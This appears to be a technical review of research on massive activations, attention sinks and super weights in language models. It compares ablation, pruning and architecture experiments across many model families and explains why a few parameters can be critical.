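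The calculation changes if a second channel holds a massive activation that does not shrink. With the two average values from Llama 2 7B, cutting the larger by 75% would rotate the normalised vector by more than 35 degrees, so later layers would receive a clearly different constant.

### How heads use the constant

The constant vector makes it easy for a head to form an attention sink. The head computes a token's key by multiplying the normalised vector by a matrix, and when only one or two channels are large, only the corresponding entries of the matrix matter. The key is then nearly the same in every text. If the head's queries tend to align with this key, the token gets a high attention score from almost every later token.

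From the third layer of Llama 2 7B onward, directly after massive activations appear, attention concentrates on the tokens that have them. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that attention scores in these layers are mostly negative for ordinary tokens and slightly positive for these tokens, known as sinks. Even a small difference in scores can concentrate attention. If a sink scores 1 and each of 100 other tokens scores −4, the softmax gives the sink about 60% of the attention and each of the others 0.4%.

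Let $p$ be the sink's share, $\mathbf{v}_{\text{sink}}$ its value vector and $\bar{\mathbf{v}}$ the weighted average of the other tokens' values. The head's output is

$$\mathbf{o} = p\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{sink}} + (1-p)\,\bar{\mathbf{v}}.$$

The two teams that studied Llama 2 7B stress different terms of this sum. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the sink term is almost the same for all tokens, so they describe it as a bias, a constant that the head adds to its output. An and colleagues point out that the sinks' value vectors are small. The sink then acts mainly through the factor $1-p$, which reduces how much the head adds from the rest of the text. The sinks' share varied between about 20% and 95% across heads and tokens, so a constant key can still have an effect that depends on the context, because the query changes.

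This factor is one way damage at a single token can spread. If the sink of a head with $p = 0.95$ stopped attracting attention, the other tokens' contribution would become 20 times larger. The same would happen in many heads and layers, for every later token.

Hybrid models, which mix two kinds of attention, provide further evidence that massive activations exist to serve attention. To save computation, they replace most ordinary attention blocks with linear attention, which stores earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory and needs no softmax over them. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that the activations peak just before each ordinary attention block. In one hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters, layer 11 writes a large value into a token's activations, and the token serves as a sink in layer 12, which then cancels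 most of the value. When the team trained smaller models with a single ordinary attention block at different depths, the peak moved with the block.

### Zero or the mean

The clearest evidence about what the trained network needs comes from Sun, Chen and colleagues, who found the same contrast in Llama 2 7B and 13B between setting the massive activations to zero and setting them to their mean values. They changed the activations only once, in the layer where these first appear, and let the rest of the network run normally. They report accuracy as the average of five tests.

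| Massive activations | Llama 2 7B, perplexity | Llama 2 7B, accuracy | Llama 2 13B, perplexity | Llama 2 13B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

In the 13B model, the intervention changes only two numbers. On two other collections of text, setting the activations to their means changed either model's perplexity by at most 0.02. The same ablations gave the same pattern in CLIP, an image model.

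The massive activations act like the constant $b$ in $y = Wx + b$, since their average over other texts works as well as their real values. Llama 2 has no such constants in its linear layers, and the massive activations seem to take their place. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call them implicit parameters. The network has to compute them anew for each text, and computing them correctly depends on a few weights in an early layer.

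The zero-ablation removes the large value from the vector and also makes all the other channels larger by changing the root mean square. Su, Sun and colleagues separated these two effects in their hybrid models. They zeroed the four largest activations of the first token before every ordinary attention block, then repeated the experiment while still dividing by the original root mean square, which kept the other channels at their normal values. The table shows average accuracy on four fact-retrieval tests.

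| Model | Intact | Four activations zeroed | Four zeroed, other channels kept at their normal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million parameters | 28.9% | 4.5% | 15.2% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 47.1% | 28.9% | 22.3% |

Keeping the other channels normal repaired less than half of the damage in the smaller model and increased it in the larger one, so the 200-fold rescaling in the example above is probably not the whole cause of the collapse. The missing value itself also matters, presumably because the sink's key depends on it. Zeroing four random activations as a control changed accuracy by less than half a point.

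Zeroing the massive activations harms hybrids less than it harms Llama 2. In the larger hybrid, zeroing the four activations raised perplexity only from 9.5 to 14.7. Su, Sun and colleagues also replaced the activations with each channel's mean over all the tokens of the prompt, which lowered retrieval accuracy to 21.9% in both models. This does not contradict the result for Llama 2, because most of those tokens have no massive activation, so the mean can be far from the first token's usual value.

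A learned gain in RMSNorm can be critical for a similar reason. Sun, Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which zeroing an outlier gain in Llama 2 13B caused a catastrophic drop in performance. The gain belongs to channel 2100, one of the two channels with massive activations. Zeroing it removes the large value only after the division has used that value to scale the other channels down to tiny values, so the next block receives almost nothing from the token with the massive activation.

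### Training models without massive activations

A trained Llama 2 needs its massive activations, but a language model may not have to develop them. To find out, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch, changing one part of the design at a time. They report training on 100 billion tokens, but the settings in their appendix, 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, come to only 10 billion.

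The three measurements were perplexity on web text, the largest activation and the sink ratio. The sink ratio is the share of attention heads in which one token from the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30% of the attention on average.

| Change to the standard design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on the output of each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
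| Extra RMSNorm on outputs, with queries and keys normalised instead of block inputs | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Each channel squashed separately (DynamicTanh) instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

All three changes reduce the largest activation by at least 86%, with equal or slightly better perplexity. An RMSNorm on a block's output limits how much the block can add to the residual stream, so an amplifier can no longer add values in the thousands in a single step. DynamicTanh applies a bounded function to each channel separately, so a large value in one channel doesn't affect the others and can't produce a constant sparse vector.

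Attention sinks remain in all three models, so they do not require massive activations. The DynamicTanh model even has more sinks, and it still uses the first token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues say it does so by other means, which they do not identify.

The result for DynamicTanh conflicts with an experiment by Qiu, Huang and colleagues, where a similar replacement clearly raised the loss. The training setups differed, so such a replacement may need its own tuning. Neither result shows whether it can generally be made without making the model worse.

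Large activations also form without the quadratic amplifier. With an older feed-forward block that has no gate (GELU), the largest activation was 3,369. With a single linear layer it was 688, and in a model made only of attention blocks it was 637. These last two designs build up large values gradually over several layers, whereas SwiGLU and GELU blocks do it in one step. The model with linear layers had a worse perplexity of 12.5.

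Size alone is a poor guide to how useful a massive activation is. Without weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small, the largest activation grew to 12,275, while perplexity rose to 10.4 and the sink ratio fell to 33.8%. Once a value dominates the root mean square, making it larger hardly changes the normalised vector.

### Giving attention another way to do little

Other designs remove the reason for having a sink, which is that a head's attention shares must add up to one even when no token is useful. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each head of a small GPT-2 an extra key and an extra value, both learned and the same for every text. With $a_i$ as the score for token $i$ and $a'$ as the score for the extra key, the output is

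$$\mathbf{o} = \frac{\sum_i e^{a_i}\,\mathbf{v}_i + e^{a'}\,\mathbf{v}'}{\sum_i e^{a_i} + e^{a'}}.$$

The extra pair can serve as a sink, and the model trained with it had no massive activations. Its final performance matched that of a standard GPT-2. A model trained instead with an additional learned token at the start of every text still developed massive activations.

An and colleagues used five versions of GPT-2 to find out which property of the extra pair matters:

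| Attention in GPT-2 | Massive activations |
|---|---|
| Standard | yes |
| Adds a fixed learned vector to the output | yes |
| Adds a learned vector whose strength depends on the query | yes |
| Extra key and value inside the softmax | no |
| Multiplies the output by a learned factor that depends on the context | no |

In the two versions without massive activations, the head can reduce how much it takes from the real tokens. In the other three, the shares of the real tokens always add up to one. The models therefore needed a way to reduce a head's contribution more than they needed a constant to add. The massive activation is still a constant, but it serves to make that reduction possible.

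The same idea works in larger models. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied the output of each head by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token's state. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. In a dense 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, perplexity improved slightly, from 6.18 to 6.13, and accuracy on MMLU rose from 59.1% to 59.6%. The loss also had far fewer sudden jumps during training.

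Sun, Canziani and colleagues added such gates to their 7-billion-parameter model:

| Gate on the attention output | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| One per channel, computed from the current state | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| One per head, computed from the current state | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One for all heads, computed from the current state | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
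| One per head, the same for every input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |

Most of the sinks remain if the gate does not depend on the context or if all heads share one gate. This agrees with the GPT-2 experiments, since a sink lets each head's contribution vary separately.

Gates do not remove the pattern completely. Su, Sun and colleagues found that in hybrid models, gates greatly reduce the peaks before ordinary attention blocks but leave small ones. The Qwen3.5 models, which come with such gates, also show peaks.

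Several other methods aim to stop extreme values from ever forming during training, an approach called outlier-free pretraining. Sun, Canziani and colleagues list replacements for softmax (such as a sigmoid, whose outputs need not add up to one), changed optimisers, rescaled weights and redesigned transformer blocks. The 7-billion-parameter model with altered blocks, whose activations stayed evenly spread throughout training, is an example of this approach.

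### An explanation from the training process

Massive activations may also help training. When many tokens attend to the first one, the gradients from all their errors flow back to it. RMSNorm divides these gradients by the token's root mean square, so in the example with one channel at 2,500, the massive activation makes them about 200 times smaller. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) argues that massive activations develop because they protect the first token from these combined gradients.

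The paper tests the idea with V-scale, a change that weakens the gradients flowing through the value vectors. Massive activations became much smaller, but the attention sinks remained. A control that changed only the gradients, not the forward computation, had a similar effect. This is good evidence that massive activations arise partly from the demands of training, since the forward computation did not require them in that control.

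The gradient and attention accounts are compatible. Sinks create the gradient pressure, so a gate that makes sinks unnecessary would remove the pressure too. The gradient account better explains why sinks can exist without massive activations. Under this account, the trained network is still just as dependent on massive activations, because later layers adapt during training to whatever constant they receive.

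How the growth happens is less clear. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) attributes it to weight decay in its subtitle. But in the 7-billion-parameter runs, the largest activation was more than three times as large without weight decay as with it, so weight decay cannot be necessary in every setup.

### Whether such models still have super weights

If a super weight matters because it creates a massive activation, a model without massive activations might have no super weights. Nobody appears to have published a direct test. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained the most suitable models for one, but they did not remove any weights. Their models have the same size and training data but very different largest activations.

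The nearest result for a single model is inconclusive. Gemma 2 applies RMSNorm to the output of each block as well as to its input, much like the design that reduced the largest activation to 520. The 9-billion-parameter version kept working after Subramanian and colleagues removed two weights, but they chose them by size, which does not reliably identify super weights.

Removing many weights at once gives more encouraging results. An and colleagues compared their GPT-2 with the context-dependent factor to a standard GPT-2, which has almost the same perplexity on WikiText-2 when intact:

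| Model | Intact | Weights stored in 8 bits | Half of the weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-2 | 27.2 | 93.4 | 7,236 |
| GPT-2 with context-dependent factor | 27.0 | 29.2 | 39.5 |

The change adds less than 0.1% to the number of parameters and prevents the collapse. The experiment does not show whether the standard model failed from losing a few critical weights or from the combined loss of many, so it does not establish that the modified model would survive losing its single most important weight.

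Shrinking the massive activation may not be enough to stop a network from depending on a few critical parameters. A model with normalised block outputs still has attention sinks in 45% of its heads, and something has to produce the keys for those sinks. The critical parameter could move elsewhere, such as to the gain of the added RMSNorm. The model would then resemble BERT, which also normalises after each block and depends on a few gains and biases. In the GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value, that pair serves as the sink, and removing it could be just as harmful as removing a single critical weight, although the pair consists of many numbers.

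A useful test would start from each model's activations, as Yu and colleagues did, rather than the size of its weights. It would zero the weights that contribute most to the largest activation in each layer, along with the largest gains, and compare the damage across the matched models. A design that builds up large values over many layers may have no single weight that controls them, which would make it a good candidate for a model without super weights.

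## Which models collapse, and how many parts must be removed

Llama-7B collapses without one particular weight. Llama 3.2 1B can lose any three of four critical activations with little damage, but collapses when it loses all four. Gemma 3 12B hardly changes even when researchers set its massive activations to zero. How many parts researchers have to remove depends on the model, how they search for those parts, and what they count as a collapse.

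### A search through 21 models

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal breaks a model. They tested 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Because nobody can try every possible set, their search has two stages:

1. Run a short Wikipedia text through the model, then run it 100 more times with random noise added to the token vectors at the input. Rank the neurons by how much the noise changes their values on average.
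2. Set the top neuron to zero, then the top two, then the top three, and stop when perplexity on the text has risen at least tenfold.

With $A_s$ as the normal value of neuron $s$ and $\tilde{A}_{s,i}$ as its value in noisy run $i$, the ranking score is

$$\mathrm{Imp}(s) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|A_s - \tilde{A}_{s,i}\right|.$$

The search reached the tenfold threshold in all 21 models by removing 3 to 45 neurons. The table shows nine of these models, all instruction-tuned except Gemma-7B.

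| Model | Neurons set to zero | Perplexity on WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 3 | 18.2 → 1.8 million |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4 | 17.7 → 1.6 million |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11 | 12.4 → 401 |
| Phi-3-mini | 13 | 8.2 → 95,000 |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 → 6 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10 | 9.8 → 96,000 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 45 | 7.4 → 101 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 | 5.4 → 3.9 million |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3 | 10.2 → 22,000 |

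The number of parts that must be removed does not rise with model size. Perplexity rose by 20 orders of magnitude in Gemma-7B, although the paper's abstract links that rise to a 72-billion-parameter model. In Qwen2.5 72B, perplexity rose about 2,200-fold.

A tenfold rise is a lenient threshold for collapse, and Qwen2.5 32B barely meets it. With a hundredfold threshold, the search found no suitable set within 1,000 neurons. In Gemma-7B, removing the same three neurons was enough at every threshold up to 20 orders of magnitude. The figure of 45 is therefore better evidence that Qwen2.5 32B resists this kind of damage than that it has 45 critical neurons. The search also adds neurons strictly in order of score, so a large set may include some that contribute nothing.

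After the removal, Llama 3.3 70B answered every sample question with a row of slashes or backslashes. It and two other models of about 70 billion parameters scored exactly zero on seven benchmarks, two of them multiple-choice. Random guessing would score above zero on the multiple-choice benchmarks, but the scoring accepts only answers in a readable form. The zeros therefore show that the models could no longer produce readable answers, but they don't measure how much information the models retained.

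### What counts as a neuron

Qin and colleagues report more than 1.1 billion neurons in Qwen2.5 72B, but they define a neuron only as position $i$ in layer $l$. It can't be a residual stream channel, because the model has 8,192 of those in each of its 80 layers, or about 655,000 in total.

The published fractions suggest that the team counted each value as a separate neuron at each of 115 token positions, although the paper describes the text as 30 tokens long. In Llama 3.2 1B, four neurons make up 6.43 out of every 100 million, which implies a total of about 62 million neurons. The matrices and activation functions in the model's 16 layers produce roughly 541,000 values per token, and 62 million is 115 times that number. The same calculation gives 115 for the other Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

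If so, a "neuron" here is a single activation at a single position, and a longer text would contain more neurons. "Three in 1.1 billion" then makes critical neurons sound rarer than they are. On this reading, they also resemble massive activations, which are single values too. Their location fits, since most are outputs of down-projections in the first layers, where blocks write massive activations, and the last layers, where blocks cancel them.

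Qin and colleagues argue that these neurons are not just unusually large values, because the collapse is the same in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic. That result rules out a numerical error but not a large activation. Their comparison of search methods is better evidence. In the three largest models, removing up to 1,000 neurons chosen by size did much less damage than removing the handful their own search found. The critical neurons may therefore overlap with the massive activations without simply being the largest values in the network.

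### Four activations that back each other up

The search returned four critical neurons each for Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.2 3B. Qin and colleagues then removed every possible combination of the four, which they numbered 0 to 3:

| Neurons removed | Perplexity, Llama 3.2 1B | Perplexity, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.92 | 13.47 |
| 0 | 18.48 | 13.67 |
| 1 | 18.31 | 13.67 |
| 2 | 18.42 | 13.54 |
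| 3 | 18.12 | 13.44 |
| 0, 1 | 19.57 | 14.16 |
| 0, 2 | 19.68 | 13.98 |
| 0, 3 | 19.19 | 14.02 |
| 1, 2 | 19.39 | 13.96 |
| 1, 3 | 18.98 | 14.19 |
| 2, 3 | 19.08 | 13.86 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 24.85 | 18.62 |
| 0, 1, 3 | 23.83 | 17.78 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 23.46 | 15.39 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 22.69 | 30.22 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

In the 1B model, any one of the four parts is almost enough to keep the model working. The four single removals raise the average loss per token by a total of 0.09, but removing all four together raises it by 11.4, more than 100 times as much. A saliency score computed for one part at a time would therefore make all four look nearly dispensable.

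Neurons 0 and 1 compensate for each other's removal less evenly in the 3B model. Perplexity is 15.4 with only neuron 1 left and 30.2 with only neuron 0 left.

The table shows that the model fails only when every neuron in the group is removed. This is evidence against Qin and colleagues' description of the group as a tightly coupled circuit in which each neuron depends on the others, because removing any one neuron from such a circuit would disable the whole group.

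Another experiment suggests what the members have in common. The team multiplied the critical activations of two models by various factors instead of removing them:

| Factor | Perplexity, Llama 3.3 70B | Perplexity, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |
| 5 | 1,296 | 12.5 |

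Reversing the sign of the massive activations does far less harm than setting them to zero, so their size seems to matter more than their sign. This fits with RMSNorm, since the root mean square ignores signs. But RMSNorm doesn't easily explain why 30% of the original value is already too little, because a massive activation reduced to that level would usually still dominate the token.

The number four also matches the number of critical weights in Llama 3.2 1B, all of which carry the output of unit 1417. If the four neurons are the activations that those weights produce, they are redundant with one another, but removing unit 1417 would eliminate all four.

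### How the search decides what turns up

Subramanian and colleagues saw no change after removing two weights from Llama 3.2 1B. The subset test gives a second reason for this, besides their choice of weights. Even removing two of the model's four critical neurons raises its perplexity by at most 10%, so an experiment that removes only two parts can't reveal a group of four that can compensate for each other.

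Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, searched by activation size and set all massive activations to zero, as Sun, Chen and colleagues had done in Llama 2. The table compares the three searches. The absolute perplexities differ because the teams used different versions of the models and different test settings.

| Model | Two largest weights set to zero | Massive activations set to zero | Critical neurons set to zero |
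|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.96 → 11.96 | 9.07 → 6,249 | 17.7 → 1.6 million |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.51 → 9.51 | 7.26 → 18,441 | 13.4 → 379,000 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12.21 → 12.21 | – | 12.4 → 401 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.08 → 24.04 | 6.38 → 7.09 | – |

Three of these models look robust when one removes their largest weights, but fragile when one uses their activations to choose what to remove. Gemma 2 9B, however, also survives the loss of its massive activations. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports that models also collapse after the removal of an extremely small subset of the neurons that remain highly active across many kinds of task.

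### Massive activations that do little harm when removed

Exceptions like Gemma 2 9B are not rare. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in 17 of the 18 models they tested. In eight of those 17, setting the activations to zero raised perplexity on WikiText by about 11% or less.

| Effect of setting massive activations to zero | Models |
|---|---|
| Perplexity rises by about 11% or less | GPT-2, OPT-6.7B, Phi-2, Phi-4, Falcon 2 11B, Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 12B |
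| Perplexity rises 10- to 25-fold | Falcon-7B, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 4B |
| Perplexity rises several hundredfold or more | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B, Gemma-7B |
| No massive activations found | OLMo 2 7B |

Setting the activations to their average values instead was almost harmless in every model. The earlier finding from Llama 2 that these activations act as constants therefore holds widely, but only some models fail without them.

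Size does not predict which models within a family collapse. In Gemma 3, the 4B model is badly damaged, while the 1B and 12B models are not. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator, only a weak pattern in which massive activations tend to be critical if they appear within a few early layers, stay constant and then vanish near the end, as in Llama 2 7B. Zeroing them is nearly harmless in Falcon 2 11B, where they grow in several steps through the middle layers.

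One possible reason is that the experiment changes the activations only once, at the layer where they first appear. In a network that builds them up over many layers, later blocks can restore much of what the intervention removed. A model with a low score in this test may therefore still need the constant but have several sources for it.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward block of a layer with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a small matrix called the router scores all the experts, and only the few with the highest scores process the token. With $\mathcal{E}$ as the set of chosen experts, $f_e$ as the computation of expert $e$ and $\pi_e$ as its share, the output is

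$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}} \pi_e(\mathbf{x})\, f_e(\mathbf{x}).$$

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each, or 6,144 in total, and its router picks 8 experts per layer for each token (Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*). One might expect this design to keep a model from depending on any single expert, because most experts are idle for most tokens.

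It does not. Su, Li and colleagues, in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found a few experts that produce the massive activations, which they call super experts. An expert qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- It lies in a layer where massive activations form.
- The largest output of its down-projection is in the top 0.5% of all experts.
- That output is more than a tenth of the largest in the model.

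In Qwen3-30B-A3B, three experts qualify as super experts, one each in layers 1, 2 and 3. Their largest outputs are 744, 540 and 430, while no other expert exceeds 64. Researchers removed the super experts of four models by skipping them whenever the router selected them.

| Model | Experts removed | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 8.70 → 59.86 | 89.6% → 42.4% |
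| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 6.31 → 10.75 | 37.8% → 9.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 of 256 | 3.84 → 6.23 | 57.3% → 24.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 3.33 → 5.18 | – |

Removing the same number of random experts changed perplexity by at most 0.03.

None of these perplexity increases reaches the tenfold threshold used in the search for critical neurons. DeepSeek-R1's perplexity rose only moderately, but its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 4.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 79.3% to zero on the 2024 questions of AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of steps before it answers. Qwen3-30B-A3B in its reasoning mode also dropped to zero on AIME. In nearly every MATH-500 answer, the damaged model repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

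Perplexity can understate this kind of damage because the model predicts each token from correct preceding text. When the model generates its own text, each new token also depends on its earlier errors, which can accumulate over a long chain of reasoning.

The mechanism resembles the one in ordinary models but is spread over several layers. The router gives the super experts very high scores for the first token, so they almost always process it. Each of the three super experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B then adds to that token's massive activation. Removing them eliminates the massive activations and weakens the attention sink at the first token by about 90% in most layers. In Llama-7B, by contrast, removing the super weight left the sinks in place.

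Each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B contains millions of weights. Wesel tested whether the model depends on single weights within its experts, in an experiment published on Ceramic AI's blog in September 2025. He applied the super-weight search to four mixture-of-experts models and found candidates in all of them, but removing the candidates stopped only the Qwen3 model from writing coherent text. Its three critical weights are in the same three experts that Su, Li and colleagues had identified. At ordinary settings, the damaged model often ended its message immediately, so the sample outputs of nonsense were generated with a much more random choice of tokens.

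Wesel suggests that training explains the difference. Developers penalise a router that sends too many tokens to the same experts. The Qwen3 team applied this penalty across a large batch of text, while the developers of the other three models applied it to smaller portions, leaving experts less room to specialise. He did not test this explanation, and a proper test would require expensive training runs. It also can't explain why mixture-of-experts models in general would avoid critical parts, because Su, Li and colleagues found super experts in all four models they tested. In Wesel's other models, large spikes remained after he removed the candidates, so his search may have missed their source.

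### A diffusion language model

Unlike all these models, LLaDA-8B is a diffusion language model, which starts from a sequence of masked tokens and fills them in over many steps instead of generating text from left to right. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu, 2026) compared it with Llama 3.1 8B, which has a nearly identical architecture.

LLaDA has one channel, number 3848, that is up to five times as large as the next largest. Unlike a massive activation, it is large at every token position, and it stays large through the first half of the layers. Removing it lowered accuracy on a small sample of GSM8K from 83% to 0%. With the channel removed, the model answered a question about the price of some glasses by repeating the word "buy". Removing the largest channel of Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy only from 83% to 79%.

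The comparison does not rule out critical channels in Llama 3.1 8B. The smaller, related models Llama 3.2 1B and 3B survive the loss of any single critical neuron, and other channels could compensate in the same way when Llama 3.1 8B loses one. Removing three neurons was enough to break DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek built from Llama 3.1 8B.

LLaDA nevertheless tolerates ordinary compression better than Llama. After Wanda removed half of the weights, LLaDA solved almost twice as many GSM8K problems as Llama. Storing the weights in 3 bits lowered LLaDA's score by 1.8 points and Llama's by 64.7. Conzelmann and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in LLaDA's early layers, whose outputs are nearly identical, and note that Wanda protects the critical channel.

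They also trained two models with 160 million parameters on the same text, one to fill in masked tokens and one to write from left to right, and concluded that the training objective causes the redundancy. DREAM-7B, a diffusion model that its developers started from the finished weights of Qwen2.5 7B, has layers that look almost the same as Qwen's, which supports a link between the redundancy and training from scratch.

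### Vision-language models

Most vision-language models combine a trained language model with a component that turns images into tokens. The language model keeps its massive activation on the first text token, and image tokens can develop massive activations in the same channels.

Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Spike*, examined 25 such models and found massive activations on image tokens in ten. They then changed the input to the feed-forward block that creates these activations, removing only the component that triggers them. This eliminated the activations on ordinary images in six of the ten models and reduced them in the other four. The outputs stayed essentially the same in eight of the ten.

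These activations are also unstable. In nine of the ten models, changing each colour value of an image by at most 1/255 of its range was enough to create or remove one. The models' yes-or-no answers stayed the same in at least 93% of attempts, which again suggests that the models depend little on these activations.

The visual massive activations are a by-product of the one on the text token. When Ngnawé and colleagues stopped the relevant image token from attending to that text token, the visual massive activation failed to form on 75–100% of images in nearly all of the models. Removing LLaVA-1.5-7B's two super weights, which broke the model, therefore removed the source of both kinds of activation. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) likewise reports that removing a small set of neurons makes the language part of such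 models collapse.

### Newer models and gaps in the tests

Massive activations are still common in recent open models. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 5,000 texts through 24 models from eight families. They counted a value as massive if it exceeded 100 and was more than 1,000 times the median for the same token. Twenty of the models had at least one.

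The largest values differ greatly between model families. The maximum is 696,320 in Gemma 3 27B but between 122 and 956 in four Qwen3.5 models. Mixture-of-experts models have lower maximums than dense models of similar size. For example, the maximum is 1,512 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and 35,328 in the dense Qwen3-32B. The maximum can also grow during training. In Ling-mini, it rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion.

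These measurements do not predict which models will collapse. Qwen2.5 1.5B does not meet the criterion, because its largest value is only about 570 times the median, yet setting 11 neurons to zero raises its perplexity more than 30-fold. Gemma 3 4B has values near 246,000, about 100 times those of Llama 2 7B, but removing them degrades the model far less.

The criterion can also count outlier features as massive activations, because it is applied to one token at a time. This may explain why Chen and colleagues found values of about 43,000 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, while Qiu and colleagues report that GPT-OSS models have no massive activations.

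Chen and colleagues removed nothing from the models. The next table separately lists the families in which the studies above measured perplexity after a removal and the models in which they only measured activations.

| Family | Newest models tested by removal | Activations measured only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama 3.3 70B: collapses | – |
| Qwen | Qwen3-30B-A3B: severe damage | Qwen3.5, 0.8B to 35B |
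| Gemma | Gemma 3 4B: severe damage; 1B and 12B: little | Gemma 3 27B |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1: loses its ability to reason | – |
| Phi | Phi-4: little damage | – |
| GPT-OSS | – | gpt-oss-20b |
| Ling | – | Ling-mini |

The Qwen3.5 models would be especially informative to test because their attention gates give heads another way to contribute little, and their largest activations are far smaller than those of the ordinary Qwen3 models. A search that starts from activations and removes both single parts and groups could show whether these models also lack critical weights.

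## Why the same model is both tolerant and fragile

A model can survive losing half its weights and still fail after losing one if its weights differ enormously in importance, as they do in Llama-7B. The table shows the rise in average loss per token divided by the number of weights removed. We calculated it from the perplexities that Sun and colleagues measured after pruning with Wanda, and those that Yu and colleagues measured after removing the super weight or 7,000 other large weights.

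| Weights removed from Llama-7B | Number | Rise in loss | Rise per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half with the lowest Wanda scores | about 3.2 billion | 0.25 | 0.00000000008 |
| Largest weights, except the super weight | 7,000 | 0.07 | 0.00001 |
| Super weight | 1 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

By this measure, the super weight matters about 70 billion times as much as an average weight in the less important half. The averages are rough, because the losses from deleting weights separately do not sum to the loss from deleting them together, but the gap is far too large for that to explain.

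### The error from deleting one weight

The size of the gap makes sense once one works out what a single deletion does to a single matrix. Deleting the weight $W_{jk}$ from a down-projection removes the product $W_{jk}s_{t,k}$ from output channel $j$ for each token $t$, where $s_{t,k}$ is the value of unit $k$. Squaring the change and adding it up over the tokens of a sample text gives the output error:

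$$E_{jk} = \sum_t \left(W_{jk}\,s_{t,k}\right)^2 = W_{jk}^2 \sum_t s_{t,k}^2.$$

The error from removing a weight is the squared weight multiplied by the sum of its squared inputs. This equals the square of the Wanda score, so the error and the score rank weights in the same order.

A super weight is large and multiplies the largest input in the matrix, so both factors are high. In Llama 2 7B, the larger of the two massive activations averages 2,557 and occurs at very few tokens. If the super weight supplies all of it, at one token in a 2,048-token passage, removing the weight causes a squared output error of 2,557², or about 6.5 million. If an ordinary weight contributes about 0.01 to the output at every token, removing it causes an error of 2,048 × 0.01², or about 0.2. The super weight's error is about 30 million times larger, although the weight contributes almost nothing at the other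 2,047 tokens.

The super weight survives 50% pruning with Wanda if it ranks in the top half of the 11,008 weights that feed its channel. It probably ranks first, in which case it would survive even if Wanda kept only one weight per channel.

Llama-7B therefore probably breaks at 80% sparsity, where its perplexity reaches about 5,000 under Wanda, because of the combined damage to ordinary weights rather than the loss of the super weight. The super weight could still be involved indirectly. The spike in its input depends on the attention blocks before it and on the gate and up-projections, and pruning changes all of these. If they no longer produce the spike, keeping the super weight does not help.

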